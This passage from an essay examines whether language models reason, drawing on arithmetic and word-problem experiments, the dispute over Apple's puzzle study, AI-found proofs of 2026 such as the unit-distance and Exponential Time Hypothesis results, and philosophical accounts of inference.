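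Even so, the model may have failed at lining up the digits rather than at adding them. It has to work out which digits belong in the same column, and its training never included a sixteenth column. When the researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B with labels that marked each digit's column but gave no information about carrying, its accuracy rose from zero to 72.9% with one or two extra digits, and to 34.2% with three or four. A person who can add would also probably get the sum wrong every time if they heard two 40-digit numbers read aloud and couldn't write them down.

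In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave larger models a rule for adding column by column and asked them to record every step. Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion weights, got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. A constant error rate per column would have lowered its score to about 48%, so its decline looks more like a person's. Llama-3.1-70B, with 70 billion weights, fell from 82% to zero, whereas a constant error rate would have left it at 25%.

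Yet Qwen3-32B wasn't using the rule the researchers had supplied. When asked for 55,900 + 40,560, it gave the right answer, 96,460, although its recorded steps led to 100,000. Across the experiment it got 594 sums right, but the answer matched the recorded steps in only 28 of them. Here too, the model's written steps didn't produce its answer. It must have had some other way of adding, so its failure to follow the supplied rule doesn't show that it follows no rules.

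### Forming a rule and applying it

Barman and colleagues also tested whether models can find the general rule behind a word problem. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* stand for these four numbers, her daily revenue is (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, or $18. The model had to write this expression and then apply what it had written to a matching problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53 for tests, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is $3,485.

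The researchers used 214 such pairs and ten openly available models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and SmolLM families. The models ranged from 135 million to 70 billion weights, so none was close to the strongest models of 2026. The researchers switched off the mode in which the Qwen3 models reason at length before answering.

When asked the second problem directly, Qwen3-32B got 91.6% right and the smaller Qwen3-8B got 90.2%. When the models had to use their own expressions, their scores fell to 86.9% and 72.0%. Two models that answer almost equally well can therefore differ a lot in how well they form and use a general rule. This supports the researchers' view that correct answers alone are a poor test of whether a model has a rule.

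Scores fell much further when the second problem contained 13-digit numbers. Qwen3-32B dropped to 43.5%, and Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 59.3% to 2.3%. But we can infer little from this about whether the models had found the rule. Qwen3-32B wrote the right expression for 191 of the problems in each condition. It then answered 181 of these correctly with ordinary numbers but only 90 with 13-digit ones. In the other cases it got the arithmetic wrong, as most people would without a calculator.

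### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Researchers at Apple reported a better-known set of failures in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that could be made harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so ten disks need at least 1,023.

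The researchers tested some of the leading models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and collected 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, even though they had plenty of room left. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the drop to zero.

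*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen published with Claude Opus as his co-author, argued that the tests mistook limits on output length for failures of reasoning, because some answers were too long for the models to write out. It also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. Lawsen later described the paper as a joke, according to Blackman (2025) in *Anthropic fires back*, but this does not weaken its objections.

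Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, quantified the first objection. A model needs about eight pieces of text to write one move. Thirteen disks take 8,191 moves, or about 65,500 pieces, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. They added that a model with a 99.99% chance of getting each move right would complete all 8,191 without a mistake only about 44% of the time.

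Khan and colleagues also let the model o4-mini write and run programs. It had to get twenty pairs of people across a river in a boat that held four, without breaking the rules about who could be left together. When its first plan failed a test, it dropped the plan and found one that worked. Without programs, it had sometimes wrongly labeled much smaller versions of the puzzle impossible.

These criticisms account for some of the failures but probably not all. In another puzzle, red and blue checkers have to change places. With ten of each colour this takes only 120 moves, so running out of room can't explain the failures there. But the models' trouble with the Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence that they didn't reason, because most people who had just learned the procedure would also lose their place writing out a thousand moves without a tower in front of them.

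The results are also old. Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher, blames them on a quirk of training that newer models don't have. He has an interest in saying so, but he told Quanta Magazine that it would be interesting to repeat the experiments, which would test his claim. Kambhampati thinks Apple found how far training enabled those models to follow a series of steps. He thinks newer models can follow the steps further but haven't necessarily learned the general procedure.

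It is hard to tell from correct answers alone whether a system has a general procedure or a limit far beyond the sizes tested. The same is true of people, since nobody has tested a person on sums of every length. If a system succeeded at every size anyone tried and made only scattered slips, a general procedure would be the simplest explanation. Finding the procedure inside the system, as researchers did with the small network that traced the values of variables, would be stronger evidence.

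### How three results of 2026 came about

While researchers were arguing over puzzles, AI systems began to prove theorems that nobody had proved before. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found an arrangement that does slightly better and conjectured that none could do much better.

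In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, it found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company hadn't trained it specially for mathematics or attached a program to search through proof strategies. It gave the model this problem as one of a collection of Erdős's problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

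Anthropic employees soon reported that Claude Mythos could solve the problem too. They gave the problem to separate copies of the model, had one copy summarise the resulting ideas, and passed the summary to further copies. According to The Decoder, Mythos often took a different approach from OpenAI's model.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which two AI companies' models refuted in October, was about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the goal is to determine whether any assignment of true and false to the letters satisfies them all. With *n* letters there are 2^*n* assignments to try. The hypothesis was that for some number *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*). Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm needs only about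 2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*), ignoring constants in the exponent. For any *c* above zero, this is less than 2^(*cn*) when *n* is large enough.

Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. According to Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, OpenAI's model reached a nearly identical proof the same day, and three experts then spent ten days making that proof readable. People have since published simpler versions, including one that Cook reported in late November in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

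The largest batch of results came on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic.

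### What a sound proof of an open theorem rules out

These results tell us something about how the systems work, but it takes a few steps to say what.

1. Before the system proved the theorem, nobody had found a proof.
2. The system's proof is sound.
3. So the system didn't copy the proof from its training text.
4. Its makers didn't know a proof either, so it wasn't repeating reasoning they had already done.
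5. The chance of producing a long proof by putting symbols together at random is negligible.
6. So something in the way the system works favours steps that lead to a proof.

Premise (1) is easy to get wrong. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how an OpenAI manager announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The unit distance problem and the Exponential Time Hypothesis are much safer cases, because specialists had worked on both for decades and are very unlikely to have missed a solution.

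Support for premise (2) can come from people or from Lean. In November, Anthropic released a proof by Claude of a 1979 conjecture about how hard certain calculations are, along with a version that Lean had checked. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out that Lean checks the statement in its files, which might differ from the one in the paper. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally types a statement that covers only even numbers up to 100. Lean would accept a correct proof of the typed statement. People therefore have to read the statement, but they don't have to check the proof line by line.

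Step (4) answers the familiar complaint that a machine's cleverness belongs to its programmers. Block's look-up machine does owe its clever remarks to its programmers, but nobody at OpenAI had thought of the arrangement of points, so no one else can take the credit for it. Who deserves credit also depends on how much people helped along the way, so it matters that Claude found its algorithm for 3-SAT without human input.

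The argument doesn't settle how much the systems borrowed. The proof about unit distances uses parts of algebraic number theory that specialists already knew well. Erdős's arrangement can be understood using numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1, and the model replaced these with more complicated number systems. The surprise was that the more advanced theory applied to points on a plane at all. Most human proofs also combine known ideas in new ways, so this kind of borrowing doesn't distinguish the model from a mathematician.

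A sound proof also doesn't show that its author understands why it works. Dummett points out that one can check a proof without coming to understand it, and Fortnow had this experience as a graduate student in 1985. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he recalls spending many hours checking every step of another mathematician's manuscript, then being unable to give the intuition behind the proof when his supervisor asked for it. A system might likewise write a sound proof without understanding why it works.

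### The program that lists every string

A program can produce a new and sound proof in a way that hardly anyone would call reasoning. It could list every string of 1,000 symbols in alphabetical order, using an alphabet of 50 symbols that includes a blank, and pass each string to a proof checker until the checker accepts one as a proof of a given theorem. If a proof fits in 1,000 symbols, the program will eventually find one. Even if nobody had found that proof before, the programmer needn't know any mathematics beyond the checker's rules.

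Such a program satisfies steps (1) to (4), so satisfying those steps can't show that a system reasons. But the program could never finish, because it would have to check 50^1,000 strings, or about 10^1,699. A computer checking a billion billion strings every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36. Real proofs are also usually much longer than 1,000 symbols. Anthropic's paper on the 1979 conjecture is 70 pages long.

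Systems that find proofs must therefore ignore nearly all the possibilities. In August 2026, for example, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic reports that Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. The employee asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and thousands of numerical checks. It found a new lower bound related to the hypothesis. That is a lot of trial and error for a person, but very little compared with 10^1,699.

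### Whether choosing well is reasoning

According to Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, reasoning is a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far. In their notation, a system working on a problem *x* moves from one state to the next by

s(t) = f(t)(s(t−1))

where it picks the operation f(t) in the light of the previous state. It stops at the first state that passes a test for having reached the goal.

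The listing program has a test for when to stop, but it always tries the next string in alphabetical order, even if the last one was a proof with a single wrong symbol, so it doesn't reason under this definition. Claude's search seems to qualify, because what it tried next depended on what had failed. A satnav also qualifies, because it uses the distances it has already worked out to decide which road to examine next. The definition is useful for separating a search from a memorized answer, but people who deny that a satnav reasons will want a stricter definition.

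If a reasoner must see that her premises support her conclusion, it matters why a system chooses one step over another. A model might choose a step because it judges that the step follows from what it has already proved, or only because similar steps came next in successful proofs. Bubeck indicated to Quanta Magazine that the OpenAI model behind the unit distance result hadn't used Lean, a separate program that rejects bad steps, so something in the model or its written steps must have kept a long argument free of serious mistakes. This makes it more plausible that the model assesses whether one claim supports another, but a very good habit of writing sound steps would have the same result.

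The new proofs barely weaken the view that a machine's rules belong to its makers. Its supporters can say that the makers decided what would count as success, and that the system chose well by their standard. The view doesn't require the makers to know the answers, just as a calculator's maker doesn't need to know every product. On this view, choosing well could be reasoning only if the standard were the system's own, and a new theorem is no evidence of that. But human mathematicians also learn from other people what counts as a proof.

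If reasoning means answering to others for what one says, finding a proof is only part of it. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the Exponential Time Hypothesis, said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he would have preferred a human discoverer "who could explain their thought process". The listing program could only print its string again. A model can do better, and Fortnow mentions that readers who get stuck in a proof can now ask an AI for help. But when mistakes are found, people answer for them. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company withdrew the papers over a sign error. On this view, it would be more impressive if the model could work out which of its results still stood after the error, and if mathematicians then held it to its answer.

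People who think of reasoning as a process can give the most favourable answer. If a system chooses each step by applying general rules to what it has already established, then choosing well is reasoning well. They disagree about the listing program. Lawrence and Maasch would have to say that it reasons, though hopelessly slowly, since it applies its rule exactly and they don't require a reasoner to have good rules. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's verdict seems more sensible. For them, going through the alphabet isn't inference, because the next string doesn't follow from the last one by a rule about their content. The checker's steps come closer to inference, since they depend on the logical form of the lines in a proof.

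The new proofs are hardest to reconcile with the view that language models associate and do not infer. Very good associations might explain how a model comes up with a promising idea, much as an experienced doctor thinks of the right disease at once. They don't explain as well how the model carries the idea through, because a long proof introduces its own objects, and each later step has to be consistent with exactly what the earlier steps established about them. The model could not have learned associations with these objects from any text, since it had only just defined them. Kambhampati suggests that models combine pieces that resemble their training examples and rely on a checker to determine whether the result holds. That fits systems that generate and test many attempts, but it fits a single long proof written without a checker much less well.

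Another test would be to change one assumption of a theorem that a model has just proved and ask the model which steps of its proof no longer work. If it had only learned what proofs of that kind look like, it should often pick the wrong steps or fail to notice the change. Identifying the right steps for many different changes, in theorems too new for anyone to have written about, would be strong evidence that it was doing more than associating.
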